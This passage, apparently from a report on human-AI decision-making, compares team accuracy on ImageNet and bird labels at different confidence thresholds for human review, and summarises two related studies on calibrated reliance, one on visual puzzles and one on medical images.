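| Person decides below | ImageNet: people's accuracy | ImageNet: team accuracy | Birds: people's accuracy | Birds: team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (accept every label) | – | 83.1% | – | 85.8% |
| 45% | 84.6% | 88.6% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
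| 65% | 80.5% | 90.4% | 57.2% | 87.6% |
| 80% | 76.1% | 89.4% | 52.6% | 85.9% |
| 90% | 75.6% | 88.3% | 51.9% | 83.9% |

On ImageNet, thresholds of 45% and 90% give almost the same accuracy, but the errors have different sources. At 45%, the team makes 11.4 errors per 100 photographs, and 9.6 of them are labels that nobody checked. At 90%, it makes 11.7 errors, of which only 1.4 are unchecked labels and 10.3 are people's mistakes. A hospital worried about confident errors would therefore gain little from raising the threshold unless its staff judged the additional cases better than these lay users did.

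The best threshold in the table can be identified only after seeing the results. When Nguyen and colleagues chose thresholds on separate photographs, the human-AI team was right on 88.63% of ImageNet labels and 87.45% of bird labels. Automatically accepting high-scoring labels and rejecting the rest would have been right on 86.11% and 87.38%, so people added about 2.5 percentage points on ImageNet and less than 0.1 on birds.

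Even the ImageNet gain is uncertain, because people in the experiment saw a higher share of wrong labels than they would in ordinary use. When the confidence score was below 45%, 90% of the labels they judged were wrong, compared with 63% on ordinary photographs. Users inclined to reject doubtful labels would therefore do worse in ordinary use than these estimates assume.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a similar calculation for visual puzzles. The rule took the AI's answer whenever its most probable option was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5% because the team used 95.0% of the AI's correct answers instead of 75.8%. But the share of the AI's errors that the team corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the rule replaced some people's correct answers with wrong ones when the AI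 was confident.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes a different division of work for medical images. The clinician decides every case, and the system hides its suggestion when its confidence is below a threshold, for example 6 on a ten-point scale. This spares clinicians from checking many doubtful suggestions, but any wrong suggestion they do see will have a high confidence score. To catch these errors, they would need to check suggestions even when the score is high.
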